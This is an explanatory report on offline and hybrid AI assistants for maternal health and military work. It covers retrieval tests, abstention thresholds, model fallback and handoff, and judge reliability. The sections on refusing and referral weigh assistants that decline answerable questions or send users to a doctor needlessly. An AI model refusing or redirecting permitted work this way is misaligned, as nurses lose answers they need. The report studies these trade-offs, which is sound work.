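The team began by choosing Gemma 4 E2B, a 2B model, over Qwen3.5 0.8B. Qwen ran faster and needed less than half the memory, but it often lost track of what the user had said earlier. Over 45 test conversations, an LLM judge scored Qwen 2.18 out of 4 for using earlier details and Gemma 3.89.

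In-house doctors wrote 150 questions, each with the facts and advice a good answer should contain. The search found an acceptable passage for 74 of them. Gemma answered each of these twice, once with the passage and once without. The prompt with the passage also included an instruction on how to use it, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the passage from that of the instruction. An LLM judge, not a clinician, then compared the answers.

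| Effect of retrieval on the answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| Improved | 11 |
| Comparable | 52 |
| Degraded by the returned content | 4 |
| Rated lower, with no clear cause | 7 |

Eleven answers got better, and eleven others got worse or received a lower rating in some respect, so the average scores hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 4, usefulness fell by 0.04 (95 percent confidence interval −0.24 to +0.15), while safety and correctness each rose by 0.01. Okenla and colleagues also report slightly more favourable averages that exclude the four degraded answers, but warn that these don't show the overall effect.

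HelpMum had clinically validated all the passages, so the four degraded answers came from sound advice that did not match the questions. One question asked which maternal and newborn records to keep. The search returned a passage on nutrition, and the model answered about diet. Another described rapid weight gain, swelling and headache, which can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The search returned a passage about itching. The model still advised urgent contact with a clinic but added irrelevant advice about itching.

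Perhaps the most worrying answer, from the group with no clear cause, was to a question about itching at night, which can be a sign of a liver problem in pregnancy. The retrieved passage correctly recommended contacting a health worker promptly, but the model only suggested mentioning the itching at the next visit. In other cases the model handled poor search results well, such as when it ignored a passage on diabetes retrieved for a question about convulsions.

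The researchers stopped the model from controlling whether to search, so the comparison shows how a passage affects an answer but not whether the model searches when it should.

Three clinicians gave 150 other answers from the same model scores of 0 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety, relevance and clarity. An answer passed if it averaged at least 3.2 and no reviewer flagged a critical error, and 147 passed. This is encouraging, but the reviewers agreed very little. Their agreement was 0.04 for safety and 0.07 for completeness, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. One reviewer averaged 2.63 for completeness while the other two both averaged 3.97, so a stricter panel could have failed many more answers.

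The team also ran the app on a 6 GB Samsung phone, where it completed all nine requests offline. The median time was 8.6 seconds to the first word and 14.3 seconds to the full answer. None of the nine requests used retrieval, so this test shows only that the model can answer on a phone from its own knowledge. The 74-question comparison ran on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, and each search there took about one second.

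On a simulated 4 GB phone, Android shut the model down while it was loading. Ren gives 4 GB as the minimum for the same 2B model, based on the model's published memory needs. A health ministry considering 4 GB phones should test the full app on one before buying.

### Tracing an answer to its page

Military analysts often have to justify a conclusion from written doctrine, so the source may matter to them as much as the answer. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (September 2026) tested an offline assistant for air operations on a Brazilian Air Force manual that analysts use to identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance images.

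Much of the information in such a manual is in its diagrams. The software reads the text in each figure, and a small vision model writes a caption for it. The software indexes both with the surrounding text and keeps the document title and page number with every passage. For each question, it retrieves the 20 passages closest in meaning, and a reranker scores them. It then drops the low-scoring passages and gives at most five to the language model, which must name its sources.

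An analyst can open the cited page and compare it with the answer. The page number shows where the information came from, but not whether the answer represents it correctly. An answer based on a wrong diagram caption would still cite the right page, so anyone relying on an answer about a diagram would have to look at the diagram itself.

In the pilot test, four image analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions with access to the manual. Three got all ten right and the fourth got eight. They took 26.5 minutes on average. The assistant, running a 14B model on a computer with a laptop graphics card, got eight right in 7.1 minutes.

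It reached that speed by giving only the letter of each answer. When it also had to write a justification of two to four lines, it got the same score but took 20.3 minutes, while the analyst who scored eight took 15. Dantas and colleagues consider the justification essential for checking the system's work, so the slower time is the fairer comparison. An 8B model scored five instead of seven when it had to justify its answers, though the team had also changed another setting.

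The analysts did not use the assistant themselves, and the team did not test the models without the manual. The pilot therefore can't show whether the assistant helps analysts, or whether the retrieved passages helped the models. Dantas and colleagues plan to add automatic checks that answers stay faithful to the manual.

The system can also learn from complaints offline. When an analyst marks an answer as bad and adds a comment, the comment becomes a standing instruction for later answers. In one trial, this got the model to use numbered lists. A mistaken comment would influence later answers just as effectively, so somebody should review these instructions.

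### Measuring what an assistant withholds

If the documents don't contain the answer, an offline assistant can still decline to give one. Two numbers describe how well it does this:

coverage = questions answered / questions asked

risk among answered questions = wrong answers / questions answered

Risk and coverage have to be reported together, because either one alone is easy to improve. An assistant that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has a risk of zero but would be of little use. Answering every question gives full coverage, even if the answers are bad.

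The model can decline to answer if its instructions allow it. Software around the model can also withhold an answer, using the passage-similarity threshold mentioned earlier. This check doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own knowledge. It can run before the model starts, which saves time and battery power, but someone has to choose the threshold.

Split-conformal calibration is a method for choosing it from data. The developer collects n questions that the documents can answer, runs the search on each, and sorts their best scores from lowest to highest. To lose no more than a share α of answerable questions, the developer sets the threshold at the score in position

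k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 50 questions and α = 0.1, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The software withholds an answer when a new question scores below that.

Suppose a new answerable question comes from the same source as the 50 in the sample, so that all 51 could equally well have arrived in any order. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The new question's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five, and the chance of that is 5/51, or just under 10 percent.

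The guarantee limits only how many answerable questions the threshold blocks. It does not ensure that the answers are correct or limit how many unanswerable questions get through. It also holds only on average over many possible samples, so a developer with an unlucky sample can end up with a threshold that blocks far more than 10 percent of answerable questions. The guarantee no longer applies if users start asking different kinds of questions from those in the sample.

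### The Raspberry Pi experiment

In October 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, whose company sells software in this area, reported testing such checks on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. They loaded it with 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles and asked it 300 questions. The passages contained the answers to 100 of these. Another 100 were about topics in the passages but were written to be unanswerable. The last 100 were about seven articles the researchers had left out.

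They tested the 1.5B, 3B and 7B sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. They gave each model three passages per question and instructed it to answer only from those passages and cite one, or to reply that the question was unanswerable.

The researchers measured how well the retrieval score separated the groups using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen question from the other group, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.97 for questions about the missing articles, but only 0.68 for on-topic questions without an answer.

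The gap makes sense because similarity measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question. A guideline may discuss a drug for pages without giving the dose for a patient with kidney disease, but its passages will still look very similar to a question about that dose.

The researchers calibrated the threshold 2,000 times on random halves of the data, aiming to keep 90 percent of answerable questions. On the other halves, the thresholds kept 91 percent on average, but 77 percent or less in the worst 2.5 percent of splits. The thresholds blocked 88 percent of the questions about missing articles, but the models already declined at least 91 percent of these without a threshold. They blocked only 28 percent of the on-topic unanswerable questions, where the models needed more help.

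### What the checks did to the 7B model's answers

Across all 300 questions, the 7B model gave 75 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and declined 182. The other 13 outputs had a citation mark but no text. If these count as answers, the model answered 118 questions and failed on 43 of them, so its risk was 43/118 = 0.36.

A simple rule can turn the empty outputs into abstentions. That leaves 105 answers, of which 30 are wrong, so the risk falls to 30/105 = 0.29. The researchers then added the retrieval threshold, set to the average of their calibrated values. This average has no formal guarantee of its own.

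| Checks on the 7B model | Answered | Correct | Wrong or empty | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 118 | 75 | 43 | 39% | 0.36 |
| Empty outputs also withheld | 105 | 75 | 30 | 35% | 0.29 |
| Retrieval threshold added | about 90 | 68 | about 22 | about 30% | 0.24 |

(The approximate figures in the last row follow from the published risk and number of correct answers.)

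The rule for empty outputs has no downside and is worth having, but it did not stop any false statements. Risk fell even more for the 1.5B model, from 0.81 to 0.46, because the rule removed 90 empty outputs, while all 23 wrong answers remained. A buyer who sees a large fall in risk should ask how many false answers the check removed.

The threshold removed about eight of the 30 false answers, but it also removed seven correct ones. Most of the remaining errors were answers to on-topic questions that had no answer in the passages. Even with every check in the table, the 7B model answered 16 of those 100 questions.

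These risk figures also depend on the mix of questions, even when the model and checks stay the same. Before the threshold was applied, 23 of the 7B model's 30 wrong answers were to on-topic unanswerable questions. If users had asked only answerable questions, the model would have given at most 7 wrong answers alongside its 75 correct ones, and its risk would have been below 0.09. With twice as many on-topic unanswerable questions, and the same response rate to them, its risk would have been 53/128 = 0.41. A clinic therefore can't rely on a published risk figure without knowing how often its own staff ask questions that the documents don't cover.

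Checking an answer against its passage didn't help much either. Of the 7B model's 23 answers to on-topic unanswerable questions, 22 used words that appeared exactly in a retrieved passage. The rate was the same for its correct answers, so word matching can't distinguish the two. The researchers did not recheck the dataset's labels, so a few of the 23 answers may have been right. A user who glances at the cited source could also accept an unsupported answer because its words appear there.

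The researchers also tried a second small model that judges whether a passage logically supports an answer. With the 7B model, this check removed seven more correct answers and left the risk at 0.24. A larger or better-designed checker might work better. None of these checks can establish whether the stored document is true, so false passages in a properly signed knowledge pack can pass all of them.

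The experiment used one device, one family of models and short factual questions from Wikipedia, so its exact figures won't apply in a clinic. Its main finding probably will, because Ren found a similar problem with medical guidelines. MAM-AI's similarity scores separated relevant from irrelevant passages with an AUROC of only 0.72 on the Kenyan cases. A loose threshold kept 90 percent of the best passages, but only 26 percent of the passages it kept were that good. A strict threshold raised that share to 41 percent but discarded three-quarters of the best passages.

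Ren also tested whether the score could predict which answers retrieval would improve for Gemma 3n with its original instructions. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Nearly everything a midwife asks a maternal-health assistant is on topic, so the weaker result of 0.68 matters more in practice than the 0.97.

### The cost of refusing

How often an assistant should refuse depends on what a refusal costs. Let W be the harm from a wrong answer and R the harm from refusing a question that the assistant would have answered correctly. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong, giving it has an expected cost of pW and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. The assistant should therefore withhold the answer when

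p > R / (R + W).

If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the assistant should withhold any answer with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the two are equally bad, the limit is 50 percent. Applying these limits requires a good estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong, which the retrieval score doesn't provide.

On the Raspberry Pi, the threshold blocked about eight wrong answers but also seven correct ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer is at least as harmful as a missing one, but not if users have no other source of answers.

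In MAM-AI, by contrast, Ren's rewritten instructions nearly eliminated replies that sent users to a doctor, but the number of potentially harmful answers rose from 40 to 49 across the 312 Kenyan cases. Nurses would get 92 fewer replies that merely refer them to someone else, and whether that justifies nine more potentially harmful answers depends on how bad those answers are.

The balance between refusing and risking a wrong answer also differs between users. The Brazilian analysts have the manual beside them and did very well with it, so they lose some time if the assistant refuses to answer, while a wrong identification could mislead a commander. A midwife with a bleeding patient can't spend half an hour reading a guideline, and there may be no doctor to ask. A product serving both would need a different threshold for withholding answers for each.

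An assistant can also hold back part of an answer. HelpMum's safety rules for assisting pregnant women and caregivers distinguish four levels of urgency. For a routine question, the assistant should answer without sending the user to a clinic needlessly. If important information is missing, it should say so and ask for it. For a possible warning sign, it should advise prompt assessment. In an emergency, it should send the user to care immediately, without a long explanation.

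MAM-AI's users are often the people the patient has come to for help. Under its instructions, the model must never decline a clinical question. When unsure, it should still give safe first steps, but it should not guess at a dose, and it should tell the nurse to confirm any dose against the local protocol. This compromise is sensible, but a model may not follow it. Gemma 3n gave dangerous answers under the same instructions, and most of those Ren found involved badly wrong doses, unsuitable drugs or unsafe treatment.

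## What happens when the connection drops during use

MAM-AI and HelpMum's app never use a cloud model, so losing the signal doesn't change how well they answer. Many other systems are hybrids, which use a cloud model when they can reach it and a local one when they can't. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes in its guidance that AI on local devices often relies on the cloud for updates, monitoring data or fallback. When the connection drops during a task, a hybrid may switch the user to a weaker model.

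### Centurion III

Legion Intelligence (2026), which supplies AI software to the US military, announced Centurion III in May as a laptop-sized system for individuals and small teams. The company says Centurion uses customer-approved cloud models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while it has a connection. When the connection drops, it switches to local models such as Gemma 4, Nemotron 3 or gpt-oss-20b, and document search, planning and audit logging continue.

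Legion says that Centurion switched "without operator intervention" at TE 26-2, a technology trial held by US Special Operations Command. The demonstration used edge hardware from the computer maker HPE, so it is weak evidence of how well the laptop version works. Legion also cites Scarlet Dragon 26-01, an exercise in which Centurion supported Army intelligence staff, but a Legion case study offered through the reseller Carahsoft describes that system as standalone and fully disconnected, so it had no cloud model to switch from. Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026) attributes its account of both events to the company. In its announcement, Legion gives no accuracy figures for connected or disconnected use and doesn't say whether users can see which model is answering.

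In the radiology test by Munim and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b made more than twice as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. This gives a rough idea of the gap between the two models, which could be larger or smaller for military planning.

### What an outage costs

In an invented example, 80 percent of users' questions are easy and 20 percent are hard. The local model answers 90 percent of the easy questions correctly but only 50 percent of the hard ones. The cloud model answers 90 percent of the hard ones correctly, so a hybrid system sends hard questions to the cloud and answers easy ones on the device.

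| For every 100 questions | Answered | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, with hard questions sent to the cloud | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Offline, local model answers everything | 100 | 82 | 18 |
| Offline, hard questions withheld | 80 | 72 | 8 |

If the connection drops and the local model answers every question, accuracy falls from 90 to 82 percent. If it abstains on the hard questions, which make up a fifth of the total, 90 percent of the answers it gives are correct. Out of every 100 questions, abstaining prevents ten wrong answers but also withholds ten correct ones.

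The last row assumes that the software can identify hard questions. If it catches only 70 percent of the hard ones and mistakes 10 percent of the easy ones for hard, it withholds answers to 22 questions and gets about 10 of the 78 it answers wrong, an error rate of 13 percent instead of 10. Hard questions may also be difficult to recognize. Dartmouth's *AI Model Comparisons* notes that smaller local models store less knowledge, which shows most on broad knowledge questions. A short, simply worded question about a rare drug can therefore be hard for a local model.

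Hazy Research's *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026) reports that, for 88.7 percent of general chat and reasoning questions, at least one of more than 20 local models could answer correctly. The best single model reached 71.3 percent in 2025, up from 23.2 percent in 2023, but Hazy Research also describes these two figures as win rates against the strongest models, so they may not be plain accuracy. A field laptop holds only one or a few models, so the 71.3 percent figure is the better guide to offline performance. None of these figures covers clinical or military work specifically.

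The example also assumes that the mix of questions stays the same during an outage. The mix may change, because jamming often comes with an attack, and a storm that takes down a phone mast can also fill the clinic with patients. If 40 percent of the questions were hard, the local model's accuracy would fall to 74 percent, while the connected system's would stay at 90 percent.

### Noticing the loss and choosing a model

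A hybrid assistant usually detects a lost connection when a request goes unanswered for a set time. If that time is too short, a slow satellite link will cause needless switches to the local model. If it is too long, the medic waits for it to run out and then waits again while the laptop writes its own reply. A signal indicator isn't a reliable test either, since a phone can have a strong signal while the cloud service is down.

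A jammed link may fail and recover many times in an hour. To avoid changing models each time, the software can switch to the local model after one failure but return to the cloud model only after the link has been stable for several minutes. If an answer is cut off partway, the software should mark or discard the fragment before the local model starts the answer again, because a list of drugs that stops after the second item can look complete.

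Checking for a connection can be dangerous for a unit under radio silence, because testing a link means transmitting. The operator therefore needs a setting that keeps the system offline and stops it from looking for a network. An opponent can also use jamming to gain some influence over which model the unit uses. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack, in which an attacker forces a system into a weaker mode.

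There may be only one local model that fits on the device, which makes the choice simple. Loading it takes time, so a designer may keep it in memory even while the cloud is available, but this uses power and leaves less memory for other programs. The local model also has to be safe enough for the work without the cloud provider's safety filters, which are unavailable offline. In WARBENCH, small models recommended unlawful actions more often than larger ones, so a planning tool that switches to a small model partway through a task could start giving legally worse advice.

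While the link is up, a hybrid system has to decide which requests need the cloud. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists the recurring reasons as task complexity, the model's confidence, the sensitivity of the data and the need for speed. During an outage, the software can use the same criteria to warn the user or withhold an answer, for example when it would normally have sent the question to the cloud because of its complexity.

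### Carrying over the conversation and permissions

When a local model takes over from a cloud model, it needs a record of the conversation so far. The device must have kept its own copy, because a conversation stored only on the provider's servers can't be reached once the connection drops. Even a saved conversation may be too long for a small device with a context limit like MAM-AI's 4,096 tokens.

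In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when one model takes over another's unfinished work. They used 500 software-repair tasks and two pairs of cloud models, one pair from Claude and one from GPT, each with a weaker and a stronger model. The second model always received the files as the first had left them. In some runs it also received the full history of what the first model had written and done.

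| Share of tasks solved | Strong to weak, Claude | Strong to weak, GPT | Weak to strong, Claude | Weak to strong, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Strong model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Switch with full history | 65.6% | 81.0% | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Switch with files only | 60.9% | 75.4% | 72.4% | 79.7% |

(The results for a single model differ between columns because each comparison includes only tasks still unfinished at the switch.)

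Losing the connection means switching from a strong model to a weak one, and in tests of that switch, the strong model's history helped. The weak Claude model solved about 5 percentage points more tasks with the history than with the files alone, and the weak GPT model about 6 points more. *AgentBaton* (2026) provides similar evidence for two of the three strong models it covers. In most of those tests, the weaker model did better with the strong model's history in its prompt than in a log file. Results for the third, GPT-5.6 Sol, were mixed, possibly because that model doesn't reveal its full reasoning and so passes on less of it.

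Designers could save space by passing the local model a summary instead of the full history. In Ganz's tests, summaries worked about as well, but a cloud model can't write one after the link has failed, so it would have to update a summary on the device throughout the conversation. Otherwise the local model has to summarize the history itself. Compared with a summary by the outgoing model, this lowered the share of tasks solved by about 3 points for Claude and made almost no difference for GPT.

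These gains may shrink in a clinic or on a battlefield, where important facts arrive late. Ganz and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user revealed the requirements gradually. When the stronger Claude model started and the weaker one finished, the pair recovered only 31 percent of the performance gap between them. A patient's condition can develop in a similar way. If the patient starts bleeding after the connection drops, the local model has to respond, even if the cloud model handled the first symptoms well.

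A conversation history can also carry mistakes forward. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in every pairing, with the second model writing only the last reply. On each of two benchmarks, about a quarter of the 72 switches between different models had a statistically significant effect, compared with the three or four expected by chance. On one benchmark, GPT-5-nano followed the user's accumulated instructions 13 points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies. On the other, which asked questions about a passage, models sometimes stuck to earlier answers even though they still had the passage. The researchers recommend replaying old conversations through the replacement model before relying on a switch.

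Permissions also have to keep working when the device goes offline. When Legion Intelligence (2026) introduced the first Centurion in January, it said the system has role-based permissions and auditable actions. A disconnected device can enforce the permissions it has stored, but if a commander removes someone's access during the outage, the device won't receive the change. The designer can make stored permissions expire, but this may lock out a legitimate user during a long outage. For a medic, it would be safer to let access to sensitive intelligence expire while treatment guidance stays available.

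### Should the user notice the switch?

A seamless switch lets users keep working when the connection drops. A medic with both hands on a casualty shouldn't have to dismiss a message or choose a model, and a nurse in the middle of a delivery can't restart the conversation. If the link fails every few minutes, repeated alerts would distract users, who would soon ignore them.

The user may trust the weaker model as much as the stronger one. In the example above, someone who has used the connected system for months has learned that nine answers in ten are right. During an outage, half the answers to hard questions are wrong, but they appear in the same window and probably in the same confident tone, so the user has no reason to check them more carefully.

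Aviation researchers have studied a similar problem called mode confusion. An aircraft's automation has several modes, and the same control can have different effects in each. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that mode confusion becomes more dangerous when the automation can change modes without a command from the pilot. The pilot has to notice a change that nobody in the cockpit made, and may fail to step in when the aircraft does something unwanted.

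The loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 shows that telling users a system has changed modes may not be enough. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. French investigators found that one of the pilots read the mode change aloud, but the crew never recognized that the aircraft was stalling, and all 228 people on board died. The accident had several causes, including how the crew handled the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected.

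A change of language model is harder to notice than many cockpit changes, because an aircraft's instruments and movement give the pilot some clues. But the user usually has more time than a pilot, since a nurse can often check a dose before giving it. Displaying only "offline" or the model's name gives users too little information, because most won't know what gpt-oss-20b does badly. A message such as "Offline: check all doses against the protocol" would be more useful.

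The switch to the local model can be automatic and still visible. The software could carry on without asking, keep a small offline sign on the screen and label each answer with the model that produced it. It would interrupt the user only for questions on which tests have shown the local model to be much worse. This keeps nearly all the benefit of a seamless switch, so there is little reason to hide the change. The labels would also help anyone who reads the record later. They would not remove automation bias, which can affect even users who know which model they are using.

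### When the connection returns

Returning to the cloud model means switching from a weak model to a strong one, and the weak model's history may now do harm. In the table above, both strong models solved more tasks when they got the files without that history. Restarting from the original task would have solved still more, because the result would be the strong model's own score. For Claude, restarting was also cheaper than continuing with the full history, even counting the cost of the weak model's abandoned work. In a separate web-research test, however, the strong GPT model closed almost the whole gap with the full history, perhaps because the weak model had already found useful evidence.

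For a clinical or military assistant, this suggests giving the cloud model the patient's measurements, the user's statements and any documents found, but not the local model's conclusions. The cloud model could then answer the hard questions again and flag any important differences. These results come from coding and may not carry over, but a hospital could test the idea cheaply on old conversations.

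Reconnection can also leak data. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis list leakage through the fallback path as a concern for systems that combine local and cloud models. A nurse may type a patient's name during an outage because she expects the text to stay on the device. If the software sends the whole conversation to the cloud an hour later, it sends the name too. Each entry therefore needs a label showing whether it may leave the device. Legion says that Centurion synchronizes "when policy and conditions allow", but its January announcement doesn't explain how the software applies such rules to a conversation.

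Records made offline may conflict. Suppose two medics share a stock of six units of blood and both lose their connection. One uses two units and records four left, while the other uses one and records five left. If the server keeps only the latest entry, it will show four or five, but only three remain. The devices can avoid this by recording each withdrawal instead of the new total. On a maternity ward, a nurse working offline could be unaware that a colleague has already given a dose, and might give a second one before the records merge.

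If the connection drops just after the device sends an order for drugs or an evacuation, the server may have received the order even though its confirmation never reached the device. If the device sends the order again, there may be two deliveries or two helicopters. Giving each request a unique number lets the server recognize the second copy and ignore it.

### A local mesh between the cloud and the device

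A device that loses its cloud connection may still be able to reach other computers. In a mesh network, nearby devices connect directly and relay each other's messages without a central server. A medic's phone could then use a larger model on a nearby vehicle's computer and fall back on its own small model only if that link fails too.

The US Marine Corps is considering this kind of network in Project Dynamis, its programme to modernize command systems. The Corps' *Project Dynamis* page lists a decentralized mesh network and prototype computers for forward units among the project's aims. In SIGNAL Media's *Project Dynamis Is Rewriting How Marines Fight and Share Data*, the project's director, Colonel Arlon Smith, describes rugged servers the size of carry-on luggage. His team has also worked with Lattice Mesh, a product of the defence company Anduril, and has held seven rounds of tests lasting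 10 to 15 days each.

In July the software company Ditto announced that the project would also evaluate its mesh. ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking* (2026) reports that the software synchronizes data over Bluetooth, direct Wi-Fi and military mesh radios. It would operate in a framework for sensitive but unclassified data, so a unit might still need another network for classified data. An evaluation does not mean the product will be adopted. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* reports that Marine Corps documents describe tests with "degraded or denied" communications, but that it is hard to find out whether any of the tests cut off the cloud itself.

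A mesh only carries data, so its value for an assistant depends on what else is connected to it. If a nearby server could answer 70 percent of the hard questions in the example, overall accuracy without the cloud would be 86 percent instead of 82. Text needs little capacity. A prompt of 4,096 tokens is about 16 kilobytes at four bytes per token, which takes little more than a second to send at 100 kilobits per second. Several medics asking questions at once could still have to wait, because they would be sharing one server.

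A unit under radio silence cannot use a mesh network, and an opponent can jam one. If the unit spreads out, the mesh may break into separate groups whose records no longer match. The problem is easier for a hospital because its internal network usually keeps working when the internet connection fails. Tablets on the wards could then use a 30B model on the hospital's own server. In Ren's tests, models of about that size had roughly half the phone model's harm rate.

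## Testing an assistant before it goes out of reach

A fault in an offline assistant usually stays in use longer than one in a cloud service, so finding it before release matters more. The damage from a fault is roughly

bad answers = questions per day × share affected × days until the correction arrives.

Suppose nurses ask ten questions a day on each of 500 phones, and a fault spoils one answer in a thousand, or five a day. Users get five bad answers in all if the fault is corrected in one day, but 300 if it takes 60 days to notice the fault and get a correction to the phones. Finding the fault before release therefore prevents 60 times as many bad answers when correction would take 60 days instead of one.

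### The exact configuration

Developers need to test the assistant exactly as users will receive it, including the model's weights at their final precision, the runtime (the software that runs the model), the chip, the standing instructions and the document bundle. A change to any of these can change the answers.

Testers can easily overlook the runtime, the software that runs the model on a device. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave one prompt to the same 1.5B model on four devices. The model always chose the most likely next token, so its answers did not depend on random sampling. The answer was 564 tokens long on a Raspberry Pi with an accelerator chip, 646 on a Samsung phone, 819 on an iPhone and 1,789 on a laptop, and each device produced the same length on every run. The researchers attribute the differences to how each runtime splits text into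 tokens and formats the prompt. Each runtime also used its own converted 4-bit copy of the model, which may have contributed. The researchers did not grade the answers, but a safety test of only the shortest answer would leave most of the longest one unexamined.

Chips can change an answer too, because they round numbers. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a chip adds 0.0016 to 1 and then adds 0.0027, each result rounds back to 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, the rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

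Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much accuracy varied across 12 server configurations that differed in the type and number of graphics chips and in how many questions ran at once. For one 7B reasoning model, the standard deviation was 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition with 30 problems, or about three problems, and 1 point on a set of 500. For non-reasoning models of 7B to 8B, it stayed below 2 points. Calculating at 32 bits removed nearly all of the variation. A phone answers one question at a time on one chip, which eliminates two of the three causes. Chip type remains a cause, and the study tested only Nvidia chips, while phones use chips from several makers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software that fixes the order of the additions so that different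 chips should give identical results.

For MAM-AI, Ren recorded a digital fingerprint of every guideline document and of the model file used in each timing run, so a reviewer can confirm which files produced which result. A developer could fingerprint every part of the assistant in the same way and treat any new combination of parts as untested until it has at least answered a short standard set of questions.

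### The tablet and the server

One pass through the HealthBench questions would take about 12 hours on Ren's tablet, so most of the answers behind MAM-AI's scores came from a data-centre chip with a different runtime and a slightly different 4-bit version of the model. To check whether this setup was a fair substitute for the tablet, Ren ran 369 open questions and a sample of 150 from HealthBench on both, and the same judge graded all the answers.

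On the 312 Kenyan cases, the judge saw possible harm in about 60 of the tablet's answers and 65 of the server's. On the other 57 open questions, it saw possible harm in 4 of the tablet's answers and 10 of the server's. The tablet also covered slightly more key facts. Ren concludes that the server scores, if anything, slightly understate the tablet's performance. But a gap of five answers in 312 could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the two machines performed about equally well.

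The comparison did not test the app as nurses would use it. Retrieval was off, and the server's scores match those for the plain prompt, so the test apparently predates the app's current instructions. The test also used one high-end tablet, with the model running on its main processor, so Ren's warning that other phones may behave differently still applies.

The endless asterisks described earlier appeared only on the tablet's graphics chip, past about 5,000 tokens of context, so server tests would not have revealed them. Making the graphics chip calculate at 32 bits also fixed the fault, but made long prompts take 21 to 34 percent longer. On Mali graphics chips, which many cheaper phones use, the graphics path reportedly fails without any message and the app falls back to the main processor, though Ren has not tested this.

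Test results can also leave out failures. When Ren timed the app with 20 passages per question, 24 of the 54 runs exceeded the context limit and the runtime rejected them. The remaining runs would have given a respectable median time, but only for the shorter questions, so Ren left that setting out of the comparison. A tester who wants to know how often the assistant works should count each rejected question as a failure.

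### Checking the judge

Ren picked the judge for MAM-AI by comparing five models with physicians on 6,853 items. Each item was a question, an answer and one marking criterion, and each model had to decide whether the answer met the criterion. The physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria as met. The table covers the items on which physicians agreed with one another.

| Judge | Overall agreement | Agreement when physicians said "met" | Agreement when physicians said "not met" |
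|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 96% | 45% |
| Nemotron 253B | 87% | 93% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-120b (chosen) | 82% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 81% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 70% | 82% |

A program that always answers "met" beats three of the five judges on overall agreement. This happens because 85.2 percent of these criteria were met, so

overall agreement = 0.852 × agreement on "met" + 0.148 × agreement on "not met".

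A lenient judge scores well on the large first term and loses little on the small second one. The last column matters most for a safety test. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement but passed more than half of the answers that physicians had failed.

Ren chose gpt-oss-120b as the judge because it marked criteria as met about as often as the physicians did, and because anyone with the hardware can rerun it. It still passed about a third of the answers that should have failed. GPT-5 passed only 18 percent of those but wrongly failed 30 percent of the good answers. A balanced judge like gpt-oss-120b is a reasonable choice for comparing two models, but a strict judge may be better for the last check before release, since a clinician can dismiss its false alarms but won't see the errors a lenient judge lets through.

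A judge that does well at one task can also fail at another. When Ren used gpt-oss-120b to find claims that went beyond the source passages, it counted refusals and omissions as invented claims, so Ren replaced it for that test. The comparison with physicians did not cover ratings of harm, so the judge's ability to spot a dangerous dose is unknown. The same problem could affect the military tests, because FitzGerald and colleagues used a single judge, Atla's Selene 1, for all four of their question sets.

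### The same models under six conditions

An accuracy score treats all wrong answers alike, although some would do a patient much more harm than others. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy and harm separately in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (May 2026). They gave 200 written radiology questions to 34 locally run models, the largest of which needs a large server. A radiologist had already labelled all 865 answer options, 289 of them as high-risk, meaning that acting on them could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement.

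Each model answered every question under six conditions, for a total of 40,800 answers. An answer counted as dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, clinically risky and stable, meaning the model mostly gave the same answer when asked repeatedly.

| What the model received with the question | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
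| A clinician's short explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
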